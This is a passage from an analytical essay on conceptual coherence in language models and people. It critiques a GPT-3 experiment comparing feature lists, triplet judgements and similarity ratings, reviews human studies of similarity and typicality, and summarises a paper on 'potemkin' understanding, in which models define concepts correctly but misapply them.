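Agreement between two maps can come almost entirely from a coarse split between categories, and the triplets in this experiment were especially likely to measure little beyond that split. With 15 tools and 15 reptiles, a randomly drawn triplet has a 52% chance of offering one option from the target's category and one from the other. Anyone who can tell a tool from a reptile can answer these. In another 26%, both options come from the other category, such as when someone must decide whether a caiman or a crocodile is more like a shovel. Only the remaining 22% test distinctions within a category.

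Imagine two respondents who know which items are tools and which are reptiles, and nothing else. They always choose the option from the target's category when there is just one, and otherwise they flip a coin. They will agree with each other on

$$0.52+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.48)=0.76$$

or 76% of triplets. The real figure for two people was about 75%, and the map fitted to their choices did equally well. Suresh and colleagues give 78% for GPT-3's map in the earlier version. With 360 choices to predict, the difference between 76% and 78% is well within sampling error. Real people obviously know more than this about tools, and they also make mistakes, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But the figures give no sign that the triplets measured anything finer than the split.

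The coherence scores have the same problem. If the split between living and nonliving things accounts for a share $s$ of the total squared spread of the points on each map, the Procrustes correlation between the maps is at least $s$, even if they agree on nothing else. The coherence score is the shared variance, which is the square of that correlation, so it is at least $s^2$. A share of 85% guarantees a score of at least 72%, and a share of 98% guarantees at least 96%. The split may well have dominated the human maps, since the earlier version describes them as separating living from nonliving things strongly and subtypes comparatively little.

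GPT-3's verified features were coarse too. The average one applied to 13.5 of the 30 items, nearly a whole category, though some finer groups survived, including the snakes and the crocodilians. The arrangement within categories looked very different in the triplets of the earlier version, so GPT-3, and people too, may have been incoherent about which tools resemble which. A score over all 30 items can't distinguish between these possibilities.

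### Averages of people

The human scores measure agreement between groups, not the coherence of any one person. Each human structure combines answers from many respondents, and the people who listed features in Dutch were not the people who judged triplets in English. This makes the result more impressive in one way, because the agreement holds across languages and countries, but it is evidence about what a population shares. If each person's answers differed from the common structure in a different direction on each task, the averages would still agree even though no single person was very coherent.

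People differ considerably on such tasks. In the data that Ogg and colleagues used, the correlation between two individuals' ratings of the same pairs ranged from 0.363 to 0.654, with a median of 0.504. On a single task, one person's ratings therefore typically accounted for about a quarter of the variance in another's. Some of that disagreement is noise and some is presumably real difference of opinion, but averaging ratings across people reduces both.

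The lack of a population to average over is a weak explanation for GPT-3's poor ratings. The 0.456 for GPT-3.5 is already an average over 24 simulated participants, so averaging did not solve the problem for a similar model. Averaging runs of a model also has a different effect from averaging people. Participants simulated by GPT-5-mini gave nearly identical ratings, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement among raters) of about 0.95, compared with 0.49 for the eight people, so any systematic bias in the model's answers would remain in the average.

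A better experiment would have each person do all three tasks and compare the model's agreement across tasks with each person's. The model might still score lowest, but the 2023 experiment doesn't show whether it would, because it compares one model with a group of people.

### The conceptual core

Suresh and colleagues explain their result by contrasting GPT-3 with models of human memory, which posit a conceptual core that changes relatively little across tasks and contexts. In a transformer such as GPT-3, a word's representation depends on the surrounding text, and therefore on the task. So the model "may not have a coherent conceptual 'core' driving its behaviors", and its answers may rest on a different organisation of concepts each time.

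The "may" is appropriate, because the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The explanation also fits the results poorly. Every task surrounds the word "saw" with different text, so if context-dependence were enough to break up the structure, agreement should have been low for all three pairs of tasks. But features and triplets, whose prompts have very little in common, agreed at 72%. GPT-4 and its successors also make each word's representation depend on its context, yet they match people's ratings much better than GPT-3.5 does, so context-dependence alone can't explain the older models' poor ratings.

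The reasoning also has a gap, because a word's hidden state can change with its context while its relations to other words stay the same. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* proposes this kind of stability for concepts. The core of a concept would then be a pattern of relations, and no single hidden state would have to stay fixed.

Some evidence suggests that one set of representations inside a model can account for several kinds of human judgement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) extracted representations of concepts from LLaMA3-70B, an open model made by Meta. These representations predicted people's similarity ratings for word pairs, their odd-one-out choices, and their ratings of things along particular features for 52 combinations of category and feature. They also corresponded to category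 structure. This is roughly what one would expect from a core. But here researchers computed the answers from the extracted representations. The experiment with GPT-3 addressed a separate question, whether a model relies on the same representations when it answers such questions in words.

The word "relatively" matters in the hypothesis's claim about people, because their similarity judgements also change with context. The core hypothesis therefore depends on a difference of degree between people and models, so it is even more important that their scores be comparable.

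### Would sensory experience make the difference?

Another possible explanation is that the gap is real and comes from GPT-3's lack of senses. People have seen and held saws, while GPT-3 has only processed text about them. Suresh and colleagues mention this among their study's limitations. Language models lack much of the visual, tactile and auditory knowledge that might help people organise their concepts coherently, so on this view a difference in coherence "should not be surprising".

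Missing knowledge could explain why a model's structures differ from people's, but not why they differ from each other. Someone who has only read about geckos may know little about them but still use the same knowledge in every task. To explain incoherence, the reply needs the stronger claim that sensory experience keeps a concept consistent across tasks. This could be true for objects like tools, which people recognise by sight and know how to handle. It would predict that people are less coherent about abstract things such as justice or debt, which involve much less to see or touch. The experiment can't test that prediction because it used only tools and reptiles.

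It is fairly well established that models miss some sensory knowledge. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Models trained without sensory input recovered features that have little to do with the senses or movement, but failed to recover sensory and motor features.

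Even so, text holds a surprising amount of information about perception. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from six sensory datasets. The ratings correlated significantly with people's in every set, and recovered well-known structures such as the colour wheel and the spiral arrangement of musical pitches. GPT-3 did badly on the same kind of task with tools and reptiles. A model can evidently produce orderly ratings of colours without having seen any, so a lack of sensory experience is not enough to make ratings go wrong.

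Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words on ten scales. The larger models' ratings were closer to people's, and the largest remaining gaps were for animacy, emotion and socialness. This is a further reason for caution, because the reply would lead one to expect the largest gaps for perception and movement. The earlier version of the GPT-3 experiment also included CLIP, a network trained to match images with descriptions. CLIP's representations fitted the human structures less well than GPT-3's verified features did, but CLIP is a very different kind of model, so this is weak evidence about how vision would have affected GPT-3.

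Models' lack of senses probably explains some of the difference between them and people, but nobody has shown that it explains why a model's own answers disagree with each other.

### Later tests of single tasks

Since 2023, most research has studied one task at a time in more depth. In the largest study, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices each from GPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a Google model that accepts images, for triplets drawn from 1,854 objects. They fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices. The dimensions predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices and 63.4% of Gemini's among those left out of the fitting, and the same method predicted 64.1% of people's. Guessing among the three options would be right 33.3% of the time.

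With so many objects, the structure is much richer than a split between two categories. The dimensions had recognisable meanings, such as food, animals or vehicles, and 31 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions correlated at more than 0.4 with one of the dimensions that describe human choices. For Gemini it was 42. People also had dimensions for red, white and black, which the models lacked. (GPT-3.5 had only names and descriptions to go on, while Gemini and the people saw pictures.)

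Du and colleagues call these dimensions "stable", meaning that they reappear when the fitting procedure is rerun on the same set of choices from different random starting positions. This is stability of the analysis, and GPT-3.5 could make very orderly choices on the triplets and still give ratings that contradict them. The study does show that a model's similarity judgements are not a jumble.

In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, two smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the human majority on 83% and 82% of triplets, about as often as the average person did (82%). Two of the smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, scored 48% and 44%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet their hidden states were consistent with the majority's choice about 80% of the time. A model can therefore fail a triplet task without lacking the relevant structure, so poor performance on one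 task may not mean that it lacks the concept.

For features, the best evidence comes from the same laboratory as the original experiment. Suresh and colleagues had two language models complete a table of features for 786 concepts, then looked for triplets on which the completed table and the features people had listed made opposite predictions. For example, the completed table put the accordion closer to the flute than to the geyser, and the human lists did the reverse. Thirty-one people judged 1,424 such triplets, and the majority's choice matched the completed table in 86.2% of them. This is stronger evidence than the same figure would be for ordinary triplets, which include easy cases that most methods get right. The result shows that models' yes-or-no answers about features contain the similarities that people use in a quite different task. But the models did not judge the triplets, so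 the agreement is between a model's features and people's choices.

It is tempting to add these results together. If a model's ratings match people's, its triplets match people's, and people's ratings and triplets match each other, then surely the model's ratings and triplets must agree. They need not agree very well. Suppose there is a single human structure, and that a model's triplets and its ratings correlate with it at $a$ and $b$. The correlation between the model's two structures can be as low as

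$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If both correlations are 0.8, about as high as the best models reach on ratings, the minimum correlation between the two tasks is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, or 8% shared variance. The true correlation would probably be much higher, because the minimum occurs only if the two tasks depart from the human structure in opposite directions. Measuring the true correlation requires giving one model both tasks on the same items.

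Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-task experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Schiekiera and colleagues gave several newer models two tasks each, forced choice and free association. Later papers nonetheless cite the original finding as a general fact about language models. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) cite the 2023 work when they write that human conceptual structures stay consistent across cultures while language models "exhibit task-dependent variation". Their own experiment doesn't retest this claim because it used only triplets, with instructions to judge 46 round objects by size, by kind or simply by similarity. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 leaned towards kind when the instructions named neither size nor kind.

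For current models, step 3 is mostly an extrapolation from GPT-3's ratings. Repeating the experiment with the original thirty items would be easy. It would take 17,400 feature checks, 3,600 triplets and 435 ratings, which is fewer than 22,000 short questions per model, or fewer than 220,000 if the model answers each question ten times in varied wording.

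## How stable human concepts are

Disagreement between tasks counts against a language model only if people do better on the same test. People's coherence scores are high, at 72% to 96%, but they compare averages over groups. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's judgements of similarity change with the wording of the question, and experiments in the 1980s showed that people's judgements of what is typical change from one week to the next.

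### One store of features, several similarities

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, asked 69 Israeli students which of two sentences they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with each pair in the opposite order for the second group. The ratings were higher on average when students judged how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one, such as Poland to the USSR.

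Tversky explains this with a formula in which the features stay the same and only their weights change:

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of $a$ and $b$, $A-B$ contains the features that only $a$ has, and $f$ measures how much a set of features counts. When people judge how similar $a$ is to $b$, they concentrate on $a$, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. In the earlier invented feature table, the saw has all three of the hammer's features, plus teeth. If every feature counts as 1 and the weights are 1 for shared features, 0.6 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the similarity of the hammer to the saw is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the similarity of the saw to the hammer is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4.

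The weights also depend on the task. Tversky had 30 students choose which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another 30 choose which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as more similar, and in the second, 70% chose the Germanys as more different. The students knew many things the two Germanys shared and many that divided them. People seem to give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinguishing features when they judge difference. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person answered only one of the questions, but a researcher who turned both sets of answers into distances would get two different structures from the same population.

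On Tversky's account, people know a great deal about any familiar thing, and for each task they pick out a short list of relevant features. A person's conception of Germany could therefore stay the same while the similarities they report change.

### Which country is most like Austria?

Tversky's most famous example of context concerns Austria. Two groups of 35 students chose the country most similar to it from three options, and only one option differed between the groups:

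| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that people group the options and then give more weight to the features they used to group them. People pair Norway with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary and draws attention to what those two have in common.

Another explanation is that similar options split the vote. Someone who thinks Austria is most like a Nordic country has one such option when the third country is Poland and two when it is Norway. In total, 49% of people chose a Nordic country in the first case and 40% did in the second. Chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between groups of 35, so vote-splitting could explain nearly all of the fall in votes for Sweden.

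Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this on 20 sets of countries with 198 Dutch students and 201 American online workers. When people chose one country, the third option moved choices in the direction Tversky predicted by an average of 7.8 points among the Dutch and 4.4 among the Americans. The same people then ranked all three options, which shows whether they put Sweden above Hungary even if Norway came first. The average shifts in the rankings were −1.2 and 1.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. One of two further experiments, which used drawings of faces, still showed a shift of 17.5 points in the rankings, so the question isn't fully settled. But the Austria result is weak evidence that similarity itself changes with the alternatives.

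Another of Tversky's experiments avoided the problem by using ratings. People rated pairs of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland, as more similar on average when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent. Being European distinguishes some pairs from others only in the mixed list. By the same reasoning, two tools should seem more alike in a list that also contains reptiles. The effect was barely statistically significant.

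### Goodman's argument that similarity is empty

If similarity depends so much on the task, it is fair to ask whether two things have any particular degree of similarity at all. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that they don't. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Two things are similar to the extent that they share properties.
2. If every property counts equally, any two things share as many properties as any other two.
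3. So some pairs are more similar than others only if some properties count for more.
4. Which properties count for more depends on who is comparing the things, and for what purpose.
5. So a statement that two things are similar has no definite content until someone specifies the respect.
6. Once someone has specified it, the statement means only that the two things share that property, and the word "similar" adds nothing.

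Step 2 is the surprising one. Goodman treats a property as the set of things that have it. Suppose the world contains only a hammer, a saw and a gecko. The hammer and the saw are both in the set of just those two and in the set of all three, so they share two properties. The hammer and the gecko also share two. In a world of $n$ things, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties, or about 268 million for thirty things. Most of these properties interest no one, but deciding which ones are interesting already means weighting them.

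Goodman illustrates step 4 with luggage at an airport. A bystander may group the bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity is a useful notion only if one can specify the ways in which things are similar, but deny that this makes similarity arbitrary. They consider it too narrow to restrict similarity to what the senses are built to detect, and argue that comparing two things helps to determine the respects in which they are compared. In one demonstration, people tended to describe an ambiguous drawing as having three prongs when they compared it with a clearly three-pronged drawing, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one.

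People also narrow down the respects in which they compare things when a question doesn't state any. Tversky points out that people comparing the USA with the USSR usually assume they should compare them as countries, on politics, geography and culture. But the respect can still change from one pair to the next. In an example Tversky adapts from William James, Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is like Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all.

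This reply doesn't challenge the first five steps, but it makes the sixth less damaging. If the respects in which people compare things follow from the task in a regular way, psychologists can use their judgements as evidence about which properties they weigh. But then a person or a model has a separate similarity structure of tools for each respect, rather than a single one, and two tasks should recover the same structure only if they evoke the same respect.

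### Typicality from week to week

Typicality is how good an example of its category something is. Lawrence Barsalou (1983) describes categories as having a graded structure, which runs from typical members through unclear cases to typical non-members. For example, people take longer to reject a bat as a bird than to reject a chair. In a 1987 chapter, *The Instability of Graded Structure*, Barsalou argued that this structure is unstable, although Eleanor Rosch's experiments had made it look very stable, with correlations above 0.9.

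The chapter draws on years of Barsalou's experiments. According to a summary on the blog Academic Logbook (2012), two people's typicality ratings correlated at about 0.5 on average. When the same person repeated the ratings, the correlation was higher, at 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and about 0.80 after a week or more. Ratings also changed with point of view. American students judged robins and sparrows highly typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks highly typical from a Chinese one. Barsalou concluded that stable concepts in long-term memory are an "analytic fiction", and that people assemble a concept in working memory to suit the occasion.

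Open-ended tasks are even less repeatable. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reviews experiments in which Francis Bellezza had people do the same task twice, a week apart. When they listed members of a category, the overlap between the two sessions was 0.69 for the same person and 0.44 for different people. When they listed properties, the overlaps were about 0.50 and 0.20.

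Scott is not persuaded that these results show concepts are unstable. What people list depends on their mood and what they were thinking about earlier, so it is unsurprising that their lists vary. Their ratings are more repeatable, as one would expect if both tasks drew on the same stored information and listing added more noise. Most of the changes in ratings also involved moderately typical items, where a seven-point scale leaves the most room for variation. People were more consistent when they ranked the items instead of rating them.

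Scott objects to the evidence from points of view because the students may have been judging a different concept. Someone who rates swans as typical from a Chinese point of view may be using a concept of birds as Chinese people see them, just put together from unchanged parts. This objection seems right, but it makes the dispute hard to settle, because almost any effect of context could be a change in one concept or a switch to another, and people would give the same answers either way.

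### Are all concepts ad hoc?

Barsalou introduced the term "ad hoc" for categories people put together for a purpose, such as things to sell at a garage sale. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan extend the term to every concept in *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts* (2015). They argue that people construct even the concept of a dog afresh each time, from whatever the word and the situation bring to mind. People always use concepts in some context, since even a list of words in a laboratory is one. A concept's core would have to be information that comes to mind on every occasion, and they argue that the usual candidates depend on the task. On this view, a concept looks stable because people construct similar things from similar cues.

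Some evidence for something more lasting comes from experiments in which different tasks reveal the same relation. Rosch had people fill the blanks in sentences such as "… is virtually …", and they preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". In another task, people placed one item on a board at a distance that matched how far it felt from an item already there. They placed an ordinary number closer to a round number than a round number to an ordinary one. Tversky reports that the same asymmetry appeared in both tasks for colours and the angles of lines.

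Tversky also compared feature lists with ratings directly. Forty people listed the features of 12 vehicles, and 48 others rated the similarity of all 66 pairs. Counting shared and distinguishing features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72. Also considering how many people had listed each feature and how many vehicles shared it raised the correlation to 0.87. The shared variance therefore rose from 52% to 76% using the same answers. The improvement between the two versions of the GPT-3 experiment was the same size.

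Brain disease provides another kind of evidence. In semantic dementia, which mainly damages the front of the temporal lobes, people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. A patient who can no longer name a particular animal will probably also struggle to match its name to a picture or draw it from memory, which suggests that these tasks draw on a shared store of knowledge. That store also seems fairly independent of any one way of using it. Shea describes patients who have lost motor abilities that healthy people engage when they think of a hammer, but who can still name one from a picture and say what it is for.

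Casasanto and Lupyan could accept all of this. If people build concepts out of stored knowledge, damage to the store will impair every concept they build from it, and similar cues will usually produce similar results. The evidence supports a shared store, but it doesn't show that any particular part of the store comes to mind on every occasion. However, their thesis that people assemble concepts to fit the situation is consistent with almost any behaviour, a complaint Academic Logbook makes about Barsalou's version.

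### Orderly and disorderly variation

The argument about language models depends more on whether the variation is orderly than on whether a core exists. Variation is orderly if someone who knew the task and what the respondent knew could have predicted it. For example, students in Tversky's study picked the two Germanys both as the more similar pair and as the more different one, which a single set of features with two sets of weights can explain. Variation is disorderly if answers change when nothing relevant has changed. Most of the drift in typicality ratings over a week is presumably disorderly. If the correlation between sessions is 0.80, about a fifth of the variance in a person's ratings was not stable over the week.

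A researcher can tell the two apart in two ways. The first is to repeat each task, since a structure that differs between tasks but recurs within each task is not noise. The second is to estimate the weights from some items and use them to predict the answers on others. This second check is needed because someone who can choose the weights afterwards can make almost any pattern look orderly. Tversky's experiments on asymmetry are convincing because the theory implied the direction of the effect, and separate groups had already judged which countries were more prominent.

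According to step 1 of the argument, a stable concept is a single structure that guides behaviour across tasks. If this means a single similarity structure, people don't have one, so lacking one is hardly a fault in a model. If it means a single store of information, people probably do have one, but step 2 then fails as it stands, because one store can yield different similarity structures in different tasks. Step 2 could be revised so that tasks need only recover the same structure after allowing for measurement error and the predictable effects of the task. Step 3 would then need evidence that models' answers vary in a disorderly way. Low agreement between GPT-3's ratings and its other answers isn't enough by itself. The sensitivity of GPT-3.5's ratings to participants' invented names is better evidence, though only for one task.

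### How many versions of "penguin" there are

The variation described so far is mostly within one person or one population. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a concept coexist. They assigned each of 1,799 Americans a single animal or politician, from a set of ten of each, and asked which of two others it resembled more, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 different questions about their animal or politician, each one twice.

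The researchers then used a statistical model to cluster people who gave similar patterns of answers. The model is biased towards fewer clusters but adds one when answers differ by more than people's own inconsistency can explain. This produced 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same cluster ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. People were largely unaware of how much their concepts differed. Across most levels of actual agreement, they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them.

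When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues contrast this with an average "intersubject reliability" of 50%, which they take to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That can't be right, because the reliability for individual words was as low as 33%, and when about 90 people make a two-way choice, the average pair must agree at least 49% of the time, even if the group splits exactly in half. The 50% is presumably some other statistic, such as a correlation, so the gap between 88% and 50% doesn't measure how much more people agree with themselves than with each other.

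In a second experiment, on features, 16 people suggested adjectives, and 1,000 others then answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The number of clusters was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Their conceptions of seals differ, and they may also differ about what "graceful" means.

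Marti and colleagues take people's consistency as evidence against the view that every use of a concept is distinct, for which they cite Casasanto and Lupyan. This evidence is limited because people gave both answers in the same session and may have remembered the first one. The experiments also don't show that someone with an unusual conception of penguins reveals it in both tasks, because different people did each task.

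### One person on several tasks

Averaging hides most of these differences. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if two people's ratings correlate at only 0.3, the averages of two groups of thirty will correlate at 0.93. Rosch's high correlations and Barsalou's low ones can both be right because Rosch compared group averages and Barsalou compared individuals. Like the human scores in the GPT-3 experiment, these averages don't show how coherent any one person's concepts are.

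*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) comes closer to testing individuals. In the study, 125 people defined nine concepts, such as plant, jacket and game, in 100 to 150 characters. They also chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of each concept. For plant, the options were a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. A language model turned the definitions and descriptions into lists of numbers, and the researchers predicted that each person would choose the description whose numbers were closer to those of their own definition.

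These predictions were right 63.0% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and people repeated their own choices 89.3% of the time. Predictions from someone else's definition were right 60.6% of the time, so using a person's own definition added only 2.4 points. Always predicting the more popular description would have been more accurate, at 72% based on the published counts.

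This doesn't show that individuals are incoherent, because a 150-character definition leaves out most of what someone knows about plants, and the distance between two lists of numbers is a crude measure of whether a description fits the definition. A person's own definition also had a small but statistically reliable advantage. But the result doesn't support the idea that one person's answers on different tasks agree as closely as the group averages do.

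In Barsalou's and Bellezza's experiments, the reliability of one person's ratings was about 0.8 and that of their feature lists about 0.5. With those values, the two tasks would share only about 40% of their variance even if the underlying structure were perfectly stable. GPT-3's features and triplets shared 72%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reliabilities are for typicality ratings and raw lists, and GPT-3 also verified its features. Still, they make it quite possible that a single person, tested once on each task, would look no more coherent than GPT-3 did.

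The 17,400 feature checks for the original thirty items would alone take one person over 14 hours at three seconds each. Ten items and fifty features would need only 500 checks, 45 ratings and 360 triplets, so one person could do everything twice in about an hour and a half at the same pace.

### Whether a model is like one person or a crowd

A model can be compared with one person or with a group of people, and which comparison fits depends on what the model's repeated answers are like. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied this with ten open models of 7 billion parameters each. They tried to make each model answer like a group of people by raising the temperature, giving it personas with an age, home town and job, or putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question.

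One test asked each simulated person twice for the colour that goes best with each of 199 words. In a diverse population, one person's two answers should be closer together than the answers of two different people. Human answers showed this pattern clearly, and every model that gave enough valid answers showed it less. For example, people chose many colours for "optimism", while the models chose only a few.

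The other test repeated the questions about animals and politicians. Simulated people disagreed with each other about as much as real people do, or more, but their answers seldom formed distinct clusters. Only a few models reached the human level, and none of those had gone through preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. Murthy and colleagues put the chance that people hold more than one version of an animal concept at 0.43, whereas Marti and colleagues put it close to 1, so it is unclear how far the models fall short on this measure. It is fairly clear, though, that the manipulations made the models' answers noisier without producing a set of consistent individuals who differ from one another.

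These were small models, and larger ones might imitate a population better. But on this evidence, asking a model the same question under a hundred personas is more like asking one distracted person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. Averaging the answers reduces noise, but the result should be compared with one person's average over many sessions, and nobody has yet measured how consistent such an average is across feature lists, triplets and ratings.

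## Agreement between defining a concept, applying it and judging one's own examples

Similarity judgements show how someone arranges concepts, but people also use concepts to explain, sort and make things. Someone who has the concept of a haiku should be able to define one, recognise one and, with some effort, write one. If a language model's definition of a haiku conflicts with how it sorts poems, that is a more direct sign of an unstable concept than a mismatch between two similarity structures, because a definition implies which poems should count as haikus.

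*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, opens with an example from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, its words did not rhyme, and when they asked it whether the words rhymed, it seemed to recognise that they didn't. According to the paper, no person would give this combination of answers.

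### Keystone questions

The paper treats a concept as a set of rules. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that takes any relevant string, such as a poem or a proposed definition, and returns 1 if the string is valid under that interpretation and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. People can hold other interpretations, but the paper assumes that they misunderstand concepts in only a few structured ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (instead of 5, 7 and 5) will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

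If $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people actually hold, a keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all}\ x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Suppose every person believes that a haiku has either 5-7-5 or 5-8-5 syllables. Then a single 5-8-5 poem is a keystone, because anyone who rejects it must have the correct interpretation. But a model could reject the same poem and hold a third interpretation, such as that a haiku has 5-7-5 syllables and mentions the weather. It would pass the test and still misjudge many haikus. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages, and calls each string the model gets wrong a potemkin.

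An exam made of keystone questions is therefore a valid test for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people can. This part of the argument is convincing and needs no experiment. However, it means that nobody can identify a potemkin in an experiment without first knowing what counts as a keystone for people.

### Defining and applying

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They had seven models define each concept and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. These definitions served as the keystones. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then classified examples as genuine or not, generated new examples under constraints, and edited existing examples so that they would or wouldn't qualify.

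The overall "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the classifying rate is on a different scale. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no classifications right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples and failed at 40% of the generating and editing tasks, so they did best at classifying.

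The averages also conceal large differences between subjects. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the examples of psychological biases. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, which mostly have definite answers. The examples of biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a 19-year-old worries that his girlfriend is secretive about her phone, and three psychologists had to say whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people are more selfish than oneself. The majority's answer was treated as correct, so a model that agreed with an outvoted psychologist was counted as having misunderstood the concept. Some of the 41% is therefore probably disagreement about hard cases.

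The pattern is reversed for generation. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate was about 71% in game theory and 16% for psychological biases. Some of the game theory prompts asked for a table of payoffs in which a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first action with an exact probability. Another asked for a three-by-three table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. These are small mathematical problems, and someone who understands equilibrium well could easily get one wrong, particularly on a first attempt without checking.

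### Judging one's own examples

A model that misapplies a concept might have a coherent but mistaken notion of it, or several conflicting notions. To find out which, the researchers had nine models generate five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a new conversation, they then asked each model whether each item it had generated was an example. This test needs no outside judge of correctness because it only compares a model's answers with its own earlier output. The researchers doubled the rate of disagreement to get an incoherence score, on which 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is what guessing would produce.

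| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing | Incoherence (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
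| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted themselves on nearly a third of their examples, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 2% or fewer. Such low scores are evidence that language models can apply a concept consistently. Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason in writing before they answer, and DeepSeek-R1 scored better than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. But Gemini 2.0, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.09, better than the reasoning model o1-mini at 0.16. Reasoning probably helps, but nine models are too few to separate its effect from other differences in training.

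A low score doesn't show that a model applies concepts correctly. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always consistent, yet it failed at 52% of the editing tasks, and Qwen2-VL was among the more consistent models but had the highest failure rates at classifying and generating. Claude 3.5 was one of the least consistent and had the lowest failure rates at generating and editing. A model can also get a low score by producing only textbook examples, which are easy to recognise afterwards. The test would then leave out the unclear cases, where conflicting notions of a concept would affect the model's answers.

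The high scores are also ambiguous. A model that gives the same verdict on every item will agree with all five examples and none of the non-examples, or the reverse, and so score exactly 1. In game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 and GPT-4o scored 0.88. Claude 3.5 also had the lowest failure rate of the seven models at constructing game theory examples (22%), which suggests that the problem was in its judging. It may have had conflicting notions of equilibrium, but a tendency to answer yes (or no) regardless of the item would produce nearly the same score. Scoring examples and non-examples separately would distinguish between these explanations.

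### The automated "lower bound"

The paper's last test doesn't need human graders. A model that has answered a standard exam question correctly writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them. It then writes a version of each answer with a subtle error and grades both versions in separate queries. The researchers count every grade that differs from the expected one. On average, about 31% of the grades differed, which gives a score of 0.62 because the rate is again doubled.

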